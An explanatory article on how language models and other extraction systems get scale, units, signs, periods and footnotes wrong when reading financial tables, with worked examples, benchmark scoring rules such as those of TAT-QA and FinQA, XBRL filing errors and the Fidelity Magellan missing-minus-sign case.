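# Unit, scale, sign and footnote mistakes in table extraction that human checkers overlook

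## What gives a number in a financial table its meaning

Table extraction means turning a table on a page or scan into values that a program or a reader can use, each with its row, column, unit and sign. Companies publish most of their financial results in tables, and analysts now use language models (AI systems that read and write text) to extract the figures. Some of the resulting mistakes are easy to see, such as a 7 that becomes a 1 or a number that appears nowhere in the document. In other cases, the model copies the digits correctly but reports thousands as millions, a loss as a profit, or one year's figure as another's. A person who checks such an answer against the page will find the same digits there and may overlook the mistake.

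*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small models, each able to run on a single consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large US companies. The models had to give each number with its page and a word-for-word quote containing it. A program then checked that the quote was on the page and the number was in the quote. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, quoted the right line, which holds four numbers: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. It answered −2,874, in millions of dollars, which passed every check even though the right answer was 3,145.

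The quarterly report that Bank of America filed a year earlier gives 3,145 for the same nine months. Its two-tier column header lists three months and nine months, each split into the current year and the year before. If the later filing keeps that order, as its figures suggest, −2,874 belongs to the nine months of 2026, and the slip was a shift of one column that turned a gain of $3.1 billion into a loss of $2.9 billion.

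Across the ten models, Nandula counted 944 wrong answers in which the quote was genuine and contained the number given. Of these, 57% were scale or unit errors, 30% used the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% used the wrong item. Qwen3.5-9B made 36 such errors in its 1,000 answers, and 16 when it reasoned at length before answering. These are small models, so the rates don't indicate how often the largest models make these errors. The breakdown is more useful because it shows which errors a check on digits alone misses.

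### Five things that stand outside the cell

The meaning of a number in a financial table depends on five things outside its cell. The row label names the item. The column header names the period, or sometimes the part of the business. The scale line gives the multiplier for the figures and often the unit, as in "in thousands of dollars". The sign convention is how the company marks negative amounts, usually with parentheses, so (1,400) is an accounting negative that means minus 1,400. Footnotes can change what a figure covers or how readers may compare it with nearby figures.

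Figures in the same column can have different units and scales. The income statement in the 2025 Bank of America report is labeled "In millions, except per share information". In its first column, net income of 8,469 is in millions of dollars, earnings of 1.08 are in dollars per share, and the share count of 7,466.0 is in millions.

Regulation S-X, which governs the form of financial statements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lets a company state amounts in multiples of a dollar if it says so beneath the caption, at the top of the money columns, or "at an appropriate point in narrative material". Negative amounts must be shown in a way that "clearly distinguishes the negative attribute", but the rule prescribes no particular mark. It does ask companies to consider the limits of reproduction and microfilming, presumably because red ink comes out black in a photocopy.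 So a program will sometimes miss the scale if it looks in only one place, and will sometimes miss a negative amount if it looks for only one kind of minus sign.

There is decent evidence that missing context causes more of these errors than misread digits do. Markelevich (2025) drew 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and had a language model retrieve 26 accounting measures from them in three formats. The scale was wrong in 8.16% of answers from plain text, 5.81% from web-page format and 0.11% from XBRL, the machine-readable tagging format in which companies file financial statements. XBRL attaches the context to each number, so the model doesn't have to find it elsewhere on the page.

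The following table is invented. It is small enough to check by hand, and it has all five sources of meaning.

**Invented example: income statement, in thousands of dollars**

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product revenue | 41,200 | 38,600 |
| Service revenue | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Total revenue | 53,700 | 51,100 |
| Operating costs(1) | (55,100) | (46,900) |
| Operating income (loss) | (1,400) | 4,200 |
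| Tax benefit (expense) | 300 | (900) |
| Net income (loss) | (1,100) | 3,300 |

(1) The 2025 figure excludes a business sold in June 2025; 2024 is not restated.

Each kind of mistake is easy to make on it:

- Row: asked for the 2025 operating loss, a model gives 1,100, which is the net loss two lines further down.
- Column: asked for 2025 operating income, it gives 4,200, the figure for 2024.
- Scale: it reports total revenue for 2025 as $53.7 billion, when the table puts it at $53.7 million.
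- Unit: it reports the same revenue as 53.7 million euros.
- Sign: it drops the parentheses and reports an operating profit of $1.4 million for 2025.
- Footnote: it reports that operating costs rose 17.5%, without mentioning that the two years cover different businesses.

Service revenue is 12,500 in both years, so a model that reads the 2024 column when asked about 2025 still gives the right value. This is a wrong-cell match, which a checker cannot detect from the answer alone.

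### From the page image to the answer

Researchers usually split table reading into parts. *OmniParser V2* (2025), a system for reading text in images, describes three: finding the table on the page, recovering its structure, and reading the text in its cells. Answering a question about the table adds further steps. Five steps are enough to trace a mistake: recognising the text, rebuilding the grid of rows and columns, selecting the cells, calculating, and stating the answer.

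In the invented table, the change in operating income from 2024 to 2025 is −1,400 − 4,200 = −5,600, a fall of $5.6 million.

Text recognition can lose the parentheses around 1,400, which turns a negative number into a positive one. The calculation then becomes 1,400 − 4,200 = −2,800, which is half the true fall but looks reasonable. Text recognition can also drop a faint footnote mark or merge it with the word or number beside it.

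Values can end up under the wrong headers when software rebuilds the table's grid. If the software skips an empty cell, every later value in that row moves one place to the left. The scale line can also be lost at this step, because it often sits above the table and an output made only of rows and columns may have no place for it. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing (converting pages into structured text), lists the equivalent failure for charts. In one entry, the values are correct but the output gives the unit as thousands of dollars for a chart in millions. In another, the output has no scale at all.

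The Bank of America mistake is an error in selecting cells, in which everything was read correctly but the wrong column was chosen. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark built on long financial documents, reports that many failures come after a system has found relevant evidence, when it picks the wrong row in the right table or the wrong period for the right company.

When calculating, a model can subtract in the wrong order, divide by the wrong year's figure, or add a figure in billions to one in millions. It can also lose the scale when it states the answer. An error analysis in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that extracted a company's revenue correctly but ignored the words "in millions", so its answer was off by a factor of 1,000.

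*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, sorts failures in a similar way. An AI agent reviewed the record of each failed attempt and assigned it one main cause. The causes include misread digits, a wrong or superseded source document, the wrong line or column of the right table, and the wrong computation on the right inputs. Another category, which has no counterpart in the five steps, covers cases where the tested agent reported a figure as printed although the table's own totals implied a different one. In these cases the error is in the scan or the original document, so accurate copying reproduces it.

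Many current models go from image to answer in one pass without writing out a grid. The same mistakes can still occur, but the checker has only the final figure and can't see where the error occurred.

### How FinQA and TAT-QA work

Much of the research on financial tables rests on two benchmarks from 2021. Both start partway through those steps, with questions about tables that someone has already turned into text, so we can learn little from their scores about parentheses lost in a scan.

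*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses earnings reports of S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2019, taken from an existing collection in which the tables were already marked. It includes only pages with at most one table, and excludes tables with more than 20 rows or with nested layouts. Eleven finance professionals, hired through a freelance platform at about $2 a question, wrote 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages. About 62% of the questions need only the table, 23% only the text, and the rest need both.

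For each question, the writer supplied a program of up to five steps and marked the sentences and table rows that contain the evidence. The steps come from a list of ten operations, such as add, divide and table-average. On the invented table, the percentage change in total revenue would be subtract(53,700, 51,100), then divide(#0, 51,100), where #0 is the result of the first step. The answer is about 5.1%. This format has no separate field for scale, so if a question mixes $1.5 billion with $50 million, the program has to include a multiplication by 1,000.

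FinQA has two scores. Execution accuracy is the share of questions where the computed final answer equals the gold answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. Program accuracy is the share where the model's program, meaning its calculation steps and their inputs, is mathematically equivalent to the gold program. The scorer replaces the inputs with symbols to test this, so a + b and b + a count as the same. Chen and colleagues warn that execution accuracy is too high, because a model sometimes reaches the right number by chance, and that program accuracy is too low, because some questions have several valid programs.

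*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) includes scale as part of the answer. To build the dataset, the team downloaded about 500 recent annual reports, then used software to find the tables and a standard PDF tool to extract their contents. Some extracted tables had wrong numbers or surplus rows, which annotators fixed or deleted by hand. The dataset includes only tables with 3 to 30 rows, 3 to 6 columns and at least two relevant paragraphs nearby. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote the questions after passing an entry test. One verifier checked each submission and sent mistakes back, and a second checked it again before approving it. The finished dataset has 16,552 questions on 2,757 tables and their paragraphs, from 182 reports.

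A gold answer in TAT-QA has a value, a scale (none, thousand, million, billion or percent), a derivation where the answer needs one, and a source (table, text or both). In the invented table, the gold answer for 2025 operating income would be −1,400 with the scale "thousand". The scoring uses exact match and a version of F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping answers. Earlier versions of both measures ignored minus signs. Zhu and colleagues made both take signs into account and set F1 to zero unless the predicted number times the predicted scale equals the gold amount exactly, so 1,400 thousand and −1,400 million would both score zero.

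TAT-QA's rule is stricter on scale and sign, while FinQA's program score comes closer to testing how a model reached its number. Neither benchmark's gold answers have a field for a qualifying footnote, so an answer of 17.5% to the question about operating costs would get full marks on both, whether or not it mentioned the business the company sold. Both benchmarks also left out the most complicated tables, where row and column mistakes seem most likely.

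The project page of NExTplusplus' *TAT-QA* lists a companion dataset of questions on document images, TAT-DQA, released in May 2023. It also lists the release of the answers to the test questions in January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on those answers.

### Why people check, and what a reward model is

Analysts check extracted figures to make sure they are reliable, benchmark builders to produce gold answers, and researchers to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes. For *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark for reading financial documents, annotators compared the correct version of a document with the model's version side by side and judged whether each important field kept its financial meaning as well as its characters. One annotator noted that a figure of 21,829,000 should have been 21,429,000. A careful checker can catch a wrong digit like this without any knowledge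 of accounting.

Checking also produces training data. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) calls the standard recipe for the stage after initial training. People can't judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It learns from judgements of answers, then scores or selects another model's answers.

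In the usual setup a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *MSRL* (2026), which deals with reward models for images and video as well as text, writes the score as r(x, y), where x is the input (here the page and the question) and y the answer. A common training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

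$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. Instead of producing a score, some reward models generate text stating which answer is better.

In the earlier question about 2025 operating income, one answer gives a loss of $1.4 million and the other a profit of $1.4 million. If the checker notices the parentheses and chooses the loss, that choice trains the reward model slightly towards reading parentheses as a minus sign. If the checker sees "1,400" on the page and chooses the profit because that answer reads better, the choice trains the model in the opposite direction, and the stored label doesn't show that the checker made a mistake.

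The choice of comparisons used to train a reward model also matters. Li, Fan and Brantley (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained reward models without human labels by teaching them to score an image caption above an altered copy of it. Two models, each trained on a different half of the alterations, tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a text described things that were not in the image. Captions are very different from income statements, but a reward model would probably not learn to penalise a wrong scale from comparisons in which the scale was always right.

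## Thousands, millions and percent: scale and unit mistakes

The scale of a financial table usually appears once, in a caption or column header, and applies to the figures below it. Zhu and colleagues note that companies do this for brevity, and that the scale is sometimes given only in a paragraph near the table. The scale is therefore easy to lose when someone crops an image to the grid and cuts off the caption, or when a statement runs over two pages and gives the scale only on the first.

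*Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu, 2025) includes a table of yearly sales that lists $1,146.2 for fixed-price contracts and $1,202.9 in total, under headers that give only the dates. Their software turns each cell into a record of the number, its row label, its headers and its scale, and the scale is blank in the record for 1,146.2. The true scale is probably millions, since the company presumably sold more than $1,203 worth of goods and services in a year, but nothing in the record shows it.

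Many scale lines also have exceptions. Bank of America writes "except per share information", so its share count is still in millions. Other companies write "in thousands, except share and per share data", so their share counts are not scaled. A reader who confuses these similar phrases misstates the share count by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Three worked cases

A model that reads thousands as millions turns the invented table's total revenue of $53.7 million into $53.7 billion. If it makes the same mistake throughout the table, the totals still add up and the growth rates don't change.

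The calculation goes wrong when the model combines a figure from the table with one given in a different unit elsewhere. One TAT-QA question asks what share of a company's 2019 revenue came from commercial cloud services. The table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions, and a paragraph below gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion. With both amounts in billions, the share is 38.1 ÷ 125.843, or 30.28%. Dividing the numbers as printed gives 38.1 ÷ 125,843, or 0.03%.

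Confusing two currencies is a unit mistake that usually causes a much smaller error than a scale mistake does. At $1.15 to the euro, reporting $53.7 million as €53.7 million overstates revenue by 15%. A checker has little reason to suspect the number from its size.

Percentages are easy to get wrong because the same ratio has two common forms. The growth in the invented table's total revenue, for example, can be written as 0.051 or 5.1%. A model that answers 0.051% understates the growth by a factor of 100. If it answers 5.1 without a percent sign, a program that expects a ratio will interpret it as 510%. The model may also copy the table's scale and answer "5.1 thousand", which is meaningless as a growth rate.

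Percent and percentage points are different units too. The company's operating margin (operating income divided by revenue) fell 10.8 percentage points, from 8.2% in 2024 to −2.6% in 2025. If it had fallen by 10.8%, it would have been 7.3%, and the company would have made an operating profit.

The third case involves share counts. Suppose the invented company has 5.5 million shares. Its net loss per share is then $1,100,000 ÷ 5,500,000 = $0.20. What happens to a model that gets the scale wrong depends on how the table prints the shares:

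- If the shares are in thousands, as 5,500, the two multipliers cancel. The model can ignore both and still get 1,100 ÷ 5,500 = $0.20.
- If the shares are in full, as 5,500,000, the same shortcut gives a loss of $0.0002 per share.
- If the shares are in thousands and the model applies the multiplier only to the loss, it gets $1,100,000 ÷ 5,500 = $200 per share.

A model that ignores scale can be right on one company's statement and wrong by a factor of 1,000 on the next.

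### How TAT-QA handles scale

TagOp, the model that Zhu and colleagues published with TAT-QA, works out the number and the scale separately. It first marks the table cells and words that seem relevant to the question. It then picks one of ten operations, such as a difference or an average, and computes a number. A separate classifier chooses one of TAT-QA's five scales. Its formula is

$$\mathbf{p}^{\text{scale}} = \text{softmax}(\text{FFN}([h_{\text{start}}; h_{\text{tab}}; h_{\text{p}}]))$$

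Each h is a vector, a list of numbers that the model computes to represent part of its input. h_start represents a marker at the start of the input and summarizes the whole input. h_tab is an average over all the words in the table, and h_p is an average over all the words in the paragraphs. The semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end. FFN is a small two-layer network that turns the joined vectors into five scores, one for each scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

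If the scores for none, thousand, million, billion and percent were 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0, the probability of "thousand" would be

$$\frac{e^3}{e^1 + e^3 + e^2 + e^0 + e^0} \approx 0.62$$

The classifier would give "thousand" a probability of 62% and "million" 23%, so it would choose "thousand". During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right scale. If that is "thousand", the penalty is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. TagOp adds this to its penalties for choosing the wrong cells, the wrong operation or the wrong order of numbers.

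TAT-QA's scoring rule marks an answer wrong if the scale is wrong, even if the digits are right, because the last step multiplies the number by the scale.

The classifier assigns one scale to the whole answer, and its formula has no separate input for the cells that supplied the number. This probably works when every amount in a table has the same scale, but it makes exceptions harder to handle. The one scale error that Zhu and colleagues print seems to be of this kind. Asked for a closing price in March 2020, TagOp answered 0.22 million instead of the correct 0.22.

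Scale was a minor problem for these early models, mainly because they made so many other mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues sorted 100 of TagOp's errors, they attributed 84 to wrong or missing evidence and only 3 to scale. In *Answering Numerical Reasoning Questions in Table-Text Hybrid Contents*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) compared TagOp with their own model, RegHNT. RegHNT links the question, table and text in a graph and writes its calculation as a tree. It chose the right scale for 95.3% of the development questions and 93.4% of the test questions, compared with 93.5% and 92.2% for TagOp.

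Lei and colleagues then gave RegHNT the true scale for every question to see how much its remaining scale mistakes mattered. Exact match rose from 73.6% to 76.5%, and F1 from 81.4% to 84.2%. The 2.9-point gain in exact match is small, but it amounts to about a ninth of the questions RegHNT had missed. On these questions, the model seems to have had everything right except the scale.

### Newer results on TAT-QA

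Some later scores leave out scale. In *TAT-LLM*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to answer TAT-QA questions in five steps, the last of which was to give the scale. The smallest version reached 74.56% exact match, against 71.92% for GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded. The comparison favored GPT-4 because the team checked only its numbers and assumed that its scales were right, so 71.92% is the most its answers could have scored if scale had been checked too.

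Pándy and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, on 497 TAT-QA questions that require arithmetic using only the table. For each question, the model wrote a short program that returned a number and a scale. At first, 59.96% of the answers were right.

The team used software to group the 199 wrong answers by type. The largest group was 34 answers to questions about percentage changes that had the right number but the wrong scale. In the published list, 19 of these have no scale, eight have "thousand" and six have "million". The remaining answer has "percent", the correct scale, which may be an error in the list.

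Adding a line to the prompt to specify that a percentage change has the scale "percent" raised accuracy to 64.59%. Two more rules brought it to 70.82%. One was that a "change in percentage" is a subtraction, which reflects the distinction between percent and percentage points. Pándy and colleagues wrote the rules after studying errors on the same questions they used to measure the improvement, so gains on new questions may be smaller.

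Even after these changes, 77.06% of the answers had the right number, but only 70.82% also had the right scale. About 6% of all answers were wrong only in their scale. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model used for comparison, the two figures were 78.92% and 66.27%, a gap of almost 13 points.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detecting a model's mistakes from its internal states, uses an automatic grader that allows a 2% tolerance and also accepts answers that differ from the gold answer by a factor of 100 or 1,000. On the invented table, it would accept both $53.7 million and $53.7 billion. Many such matches are harmless because the question asks for a ratio or percentage, so 0.051 and 5.1 can mean the same thing.

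The other rescaled matches mostly differ from the gold answer by a factor of 1,000, and whether they are correct depends on the unit set by the context. They make up 0.9% to 1.4% of the FinQA answers and 2.9% to 5.1% of the TAT-QA answers. Not all are mistakes, since a model may write 53.7 and mean millions where the gold answer is 53,700 in thousands. These percentages are therefore best read as an upper estimate of the thousandfold mistakes the grader accepted.

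*Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) reports a higher TAT-QA score for a small model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The model learned from calculation programs written by a larger model and checked for correct results. It reached 87.00% exact match under the official rule, which includes scale, while the larger model reached 78.46% even with hints. Both results are for a filtered part of TAT-QA, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores. The small model got both number and scale right on most of these questions, but the combined score doesn't separate scale errors from other errors.

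Longer documents seem to be harder for small models. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a test on long financial statements, lists "scaling collapse" among the typical failures of small models.

### Benchmark answers without a scale

Language models can also drop the scale when they write questions and answers for benchmarks. For *TableVQA-Bench*, Kim, Yim and Song (2024) had GPT-4 write questions and answers from tables in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. Some answers left out the scale, including most of those where the scale was thousands. The team corrected the answers by hand, and this part of the benchmark has 250 questions on 205 table images.

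Thousands may be the easiest scale to forget because a figure such as 53,700 looks complete, while a bare 53.7 looks as if it is missing a word such as "million".

After repairing the answers, Kim and colleagues chose not to count the scale in their main score, which they call relieved accuracy. If the gold answer is 128 million, "128 million", "128,000,000" and "128" all count as correct. They explain that the models of the time did too badly under a strict rule. GPT-4 scored 98.8% when given the tables as text, and GPT-4V, a version that could read images, scored 79.6%. GPT-4 had written the questions itself, which probably helped. It could also have scored 98.8% while leaving out the scale every time, which is roughly what it had done when writing answers for tables in thousands.

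### FinCriticalED: correct digits with missing units

*FinCriticalED* tests how well systems turn page images into text, an earlier step than the one TAT-QA tests. Its 859 pages date from 2023 to 2026 and come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from a database on non-profit organisations. Most (637) are from legal documents such as credit agreements, and only 44 are from formal financial statements.

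Four annotators marked 9,481 facts on these pages, about 11 per page: 2,930 numbers, 1,144 dates and periods, 881 monetary units, 3,142 reporting entities (mostly company names) and 1,384 financial terms, such as "net income". At least two annotators independently marked a fifth of the data. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

The main score, fact accuracy, is the share of marked facts that the system preserves:

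$$\text{fact accuracy} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i}\delta_i$$

F is the set of marked facts, and |F| is the number of facts in it. For each fact i, δ_i is 1 if the output contains the fact with the same meaning in its context, and 0 otherwise. A system that turns (1,200) into 1,200 scores 0 for that fact.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made these judgements using the 40 characters on either side of each fact. A fixed rule then marked a fact as correct if its exact text was in the output. After the team had revised the procedure several times, GPT-4o and a human expert agreed on every fact in about 95% of 45 test outputs.

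The exact-text rule makes the score less strict on scale than the definition suggests. If the output contains the word "thousands" but attaches it to the wrong table, the fact can still count as correct. The score mainly shows whether the word appears in the output, but a reader also needs to know which figures it applies to.

The team tested 13 systems. Some are specialised text-recognition systems and others are general language models that can read images.

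**Fact accuracy by type of fact, in percent, from *FinCriticalED***

| System | Numbers | Monetary units | Dates and periods | Entities | Financial terms | All facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MinerU2.5 | 98.76 | 54.05 | 96.48 | 91.09 | 96.44 | 94.64 |
| PP-OCRv5 | 95.70 | 90.00 | 90.29 | 86.62 | 93.75 | 91.91 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.47 | 83.53 | 91.96 | 92.27 | 94.36 | 92.67 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 82.63 | 82.83 | 91.90 | 88.69 | 86.51 | 86.19 |
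| GLM-OCR | 93.24 | 88.89 | 98.53 | 97.84 | 100.00 | 96.92 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 52.65 | 64.71 | 77.06 | 74.65 | 72.86 | 65.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.47 | 97.65 | 96.99 | 93.18 | 99.24 | 96.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.77 | 97.65 | 97.99 | 94.26 | 98.48 | 96.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.72 | 86.14 | 87.99 | 91.22 | 94.40 | 89.70 |
| GPT-4o | 59.56 | 81.92 | 84.59 | 81.78 | 70.84 | 71.68 |
| GPT-5 | 66.83 | 92.35 | 94.48 | 89.19 | 91.77 | 81.65 |
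| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.59 | 97.06 | 97.99 | 94.02 | 98.94 | 97.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.24 | 97.65 | 97.82 | 94.18 | 98.94 | 96.74 |

MinerU2.5 had the best score on numbers and the worst on monetary units. It scored 95.71% on ROUGE-1, a common measure of how many words two texts share, so a general text comparison would barely show the unit mistakes. A person checking the output digit by digit would also find almost nothing wrong.

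The 54.05% covers currency symbols as well as words such as "thousand" and "million", so some of the missing units may be dollar signs, which matter less in a US filing. The percentage also doesn't fit the published count of 881 units, because 476 correct units would give 54.03% and 477 would give 54.14%. The smallest count that fits is 20 out of 37. GPT-4o was told to divide by the facts it found in the output instead of by all marked facts, which may explain the discrepancy. The exact rate is therefore unreliable, but even 20 out of 37 would be far below the accuracy for digits.

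Four other systems, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each preserved more than 97% of both numbers and units. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worse on numbers than on units, partly because GPT-4o left out 31.35% of the numbers and GPT-5 left out 24.0%. Many of their outputs broke off early.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all four of their models in the table (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so these scores are a poor guide to what the companies' current models can do. But a newer version isn't always better at this task, since DeepSeek-OCR-2 scored lower than DeepSeek-OCR on all five types of fact.

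Financial experts also reviewed 306 outputs from six of the systems, page by page. They counted a critical error if at least one marked fact on the page was wrong, whatever its type. The share of pages with a critical error was 15.7% for Llama 4 Maverick, 17.6% for DeepSeek-OCR, 23.5% for MinerU2.5, 52.9% for GPT-4o, 58.0% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for Gemma-3n-E4B. The share with no errors of any kind ranged from 7.8% for Gemma-3n-E4B to 49.0% for Llama 4 Maverick.

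These rates look much worse than the fact accuracies because each page has several facts. With 11 facts per page and an accuracy of 96.92%, independent errors would affect about 29% of pages. Llama 4 Maverick made critical errors on 15.7% of pages, which is still a lot for someone who relies on whole pages, but the lower rate suggests that its errors probably cluster on difficult pages.

### The same mistake in official filings

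Scale mistakes also occur in the XBRL data that companies file themselves. XBRL International, the organisation behind the format, explains in draft guidance from September 2025 how the data record scale. Companies can use a version called iXBRL, which puts the tags inside a page that people can read. Each tag can have a scale factor s, which converts the printed number into the full amount:

$$\text{stored value} = \text{printed value} \times 10^{s}$$

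In a table reported in millions, £10 million appears as 10. Its scale factor is 6, meaning the printed number is multiplied by 10^6 and stored as 10,000,000. A scale factor of 3 means thousands, and 0 leaves the number as printed.

XBRL software checks that the unit suits the type of figure, so it would reject revenue in kilometres. But dollars and euros are both valid for revenue, so a wrong currency can pass unless a regulator adds its own rule. The standard also cannot enforce a particular scale, and XBRL International advises regulators not to try, because companies should be able to use the scale that suits their reports. The people who prepare a filing, usually with tagging software, have to make sure that the scale factor matches the scale used on the page.

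SEC staff have found scaling mistakes in the public float, the market value of shares held by unaffiliated investors, which companies report on the cover of their annual reports. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported $800 million on the readable page and $8 billion in its XBRL data. An extra zero or a scale factor of 7 instead of 6 would produce this tenfold difference, but confusing thousands with millions would not.

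The problem continued after that reminder. In July 2025, XBRL US (2025) published a message from SEC staff, who had reviewed the public float in annual reports for fiscal 2024. One company had reported $78 million on the page and $78 in the data, which a scale factor of 0 instead of 6 would produce. The staff didn't explain how these mistakes arose or how common they are, so the cases show only that such mistakes get into official filings.

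Share counts have the same problem. Companies report shares outstanding on both the cover and the balance sheet, for slightly different dates. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) describes companies whose two counts differed by more than a factor of 100, although they had disclosed no change in their capital structure. For some, one count had three extra zeros, as would happen if someone applied a table's "in thousands" to shares already printed in full.

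Markelevich's language model avoided most scale mistakes because it used XBRL data. But one company's data listed $78 million as $78, so a model that read the figure correctly would still be wrong by a factor of a million.

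## Parentheses and minus signs: when a loss reads as a gain

A sign mistake leaves the digits and scale correct but turns a loss into a profit, or an expense into income. In one well-documented case, a person made this mistake while copying a number by hand. In November 1994, Fidelity Investments estimated that its Magellan Fund, then the largest mutual fund in the United States, would pay $4.32 per share at the end of the year. Fidelity later announced that the fund would pay nothing because of a calculation error. The fund had $30.6 billion and about 3 million shareholders, according to Deseret News' *Fidelity says calculation error means no dividend for investors* (1994).

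Fidelity's president explained the error in a letter to shareholders, and one shareholder posted parts of the letter in the RISKS Digest (1995), an online forum about computer failures. A tax accountant had to copy the fund's net gain or loss from its financial records to a separate spreadsheet. The records correctly showed a loss of $1.3 billion, but the accountant left out the minus sign. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, so the dividend estimate was off by $2.6 billion.

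The first review of the estimate missed the error. Fidelity found it while preparing to calculate the actual payment, in a process that included a review by outside auditors. The company promised to check future estimates as thoroughly as payments and to have more people review them. The shareholder who posted the letter wondered why a program couldn't do the calculation, since the accountant's mistake involved copying, not the complexities of tax law.

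Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. They attributed 19 to data entry, including Magellan's missing minus sign and a wrong date that cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million. They describe both as wrong values in unchecked cells. This description seems slightly unfair to Fidelity, where someone did review the estimate, although it's unclear from the letter whether the reviewer compared the spreadsheet with the records. The collection consists mostly of severe cases that reached the press, so it doesn't show how often people drop a minus sign.

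The error at Fidelity was twice the size of the loss because a flipped sign removes an amount from a total and then adds its opposite. If the correct total is T and it includes an amount x, the total with the flipped sign is

$$T' = T - 2x$$

In the invented table, the 2025 operating loss of 1,400 and tax benefit of 300 give a net loss of 1,100. Without the minus sign on the operating loss, the result is a profit of 1,700 (1,400 + 300). The error is 2,800, twice the operating loss. Leaving out the operating loss altogether would give a profit of 300, an error of only 1,400.

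A model can get a sign wrong by dropping the minus sign or parentheses when it reads the page, by misinterpreting them, or by subtracting in the wrong order.

### Minus signs that disappear in reading

Parentheses and minus signs are easy to lose because they are small and the number still looks complete without them. A minus sign looks much like a dash, which in a financial table often means zero or "nothing to report". A program may also miss some signs because companies use hyphens, dashes and minus signs to mark negative amounts.

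*FinCriticalED* counts a number that has lost its parentheses as wrong, but its published scores don't separate these cases from misread digits. *ORCHID* (Arróyave, Saal and Shin, 2026), a materials science project, offers more detail. It used language models to collect 73,542 values from 1,321 scientific papers. The values include formation enthalpies, which measure the heat a compound absorbs or releases when it forms. A negative value means the compound releases heat, so losing the minus sign reverses the meaning, much as it does for a financial loss.

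Many of the lost signs came from the text layer of a PDF, the stored characters that software uses to search or copy text. These can differ from what the page shows. In October 2026, the team compared Claude Opus and Gemini Flash as readers of the papers' running text. In 32 passages, control characters (non-printing codes) in the text layer led Gemini to make nine sign errors, while Claude made none.

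The same characters caused most of the mismatches when the team checked the quotes each model gave as evidence. Claude's quotes matched the text word for word in 546 of 553 cases, and Gemini's in 306 of 388. The pilot was small and compared the two models with each other, without independent human answers. Arróyave and colleagues don't explain how Claude got the signs right. It may have inferred them from context, which would be harder in a table where both a profit and a loss are plausible.

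The project normally treats agreement between two readers as evidence that a value is correct, but both readers can repeat the same error from a text layer. The team therefore used two criteria to find formation enthalpies with suspicious signs, and checked each of the 144 values, from 76 papers, against page images.

In 39 cases, the text layer lost a minus sign that was on the page. It dropped the sign in 22 cases, separated it from its number at a line break in 9, and turned it into the digit 2 in 8. Comparing digits would catch the last kind, since −1,400 would become 21,400. In the other 31 cases, the digits were presumably still right.

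The remaining 105 values had no sign on the page either. Most of the papers they came from gave only the size of the value and relied on a convention for its direction. Adding a minus sign wherever one seemed to be missing would have changed what those papers printed, so the team kept the values as they were and flagged them as unsigned.

The team also kept some values whose signs were the opposite of those in theoretical calculations, because it found no documented reason to change them. This caution makes sense for financial tables too, because an unexpected loss may be real. In a later cleaning stage, the project required evidence from the page before changing a sign, although an AI agent did the checking.

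After the cleaning, Arróyave and colleagues compared their results with a separate collection of experimental values. The signs agreed for all 160 compounds that appeared in both, but they used the median when a source had several values for a compound, so a single wrong sign among those values could go unnoticed.

### Signs that depend on the label

A model can copy every mark correctly and still misapply the sign convention. The invented table puts operating costs in parentheses, as (55,100). Another company might print 55,100 without parentheses and expect readers to subtract it from revenue. A model that adds the costs to revenue instead gets 53,700 + 55,100 = 108,800, when the correct result is −1,400.

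That mistake is large enough to notice, but the same mistake is easier to miss on a smaller line. The invented table has a row called "Tax benefit (expense)". The word in parentheses describes the numbers in parentheses, so 300 is a benefit in 2025 and (900) is an expense in 2024. If the company had called the row "Tax expense (benefit)", it would have printed the same amounts as (300) and 900.

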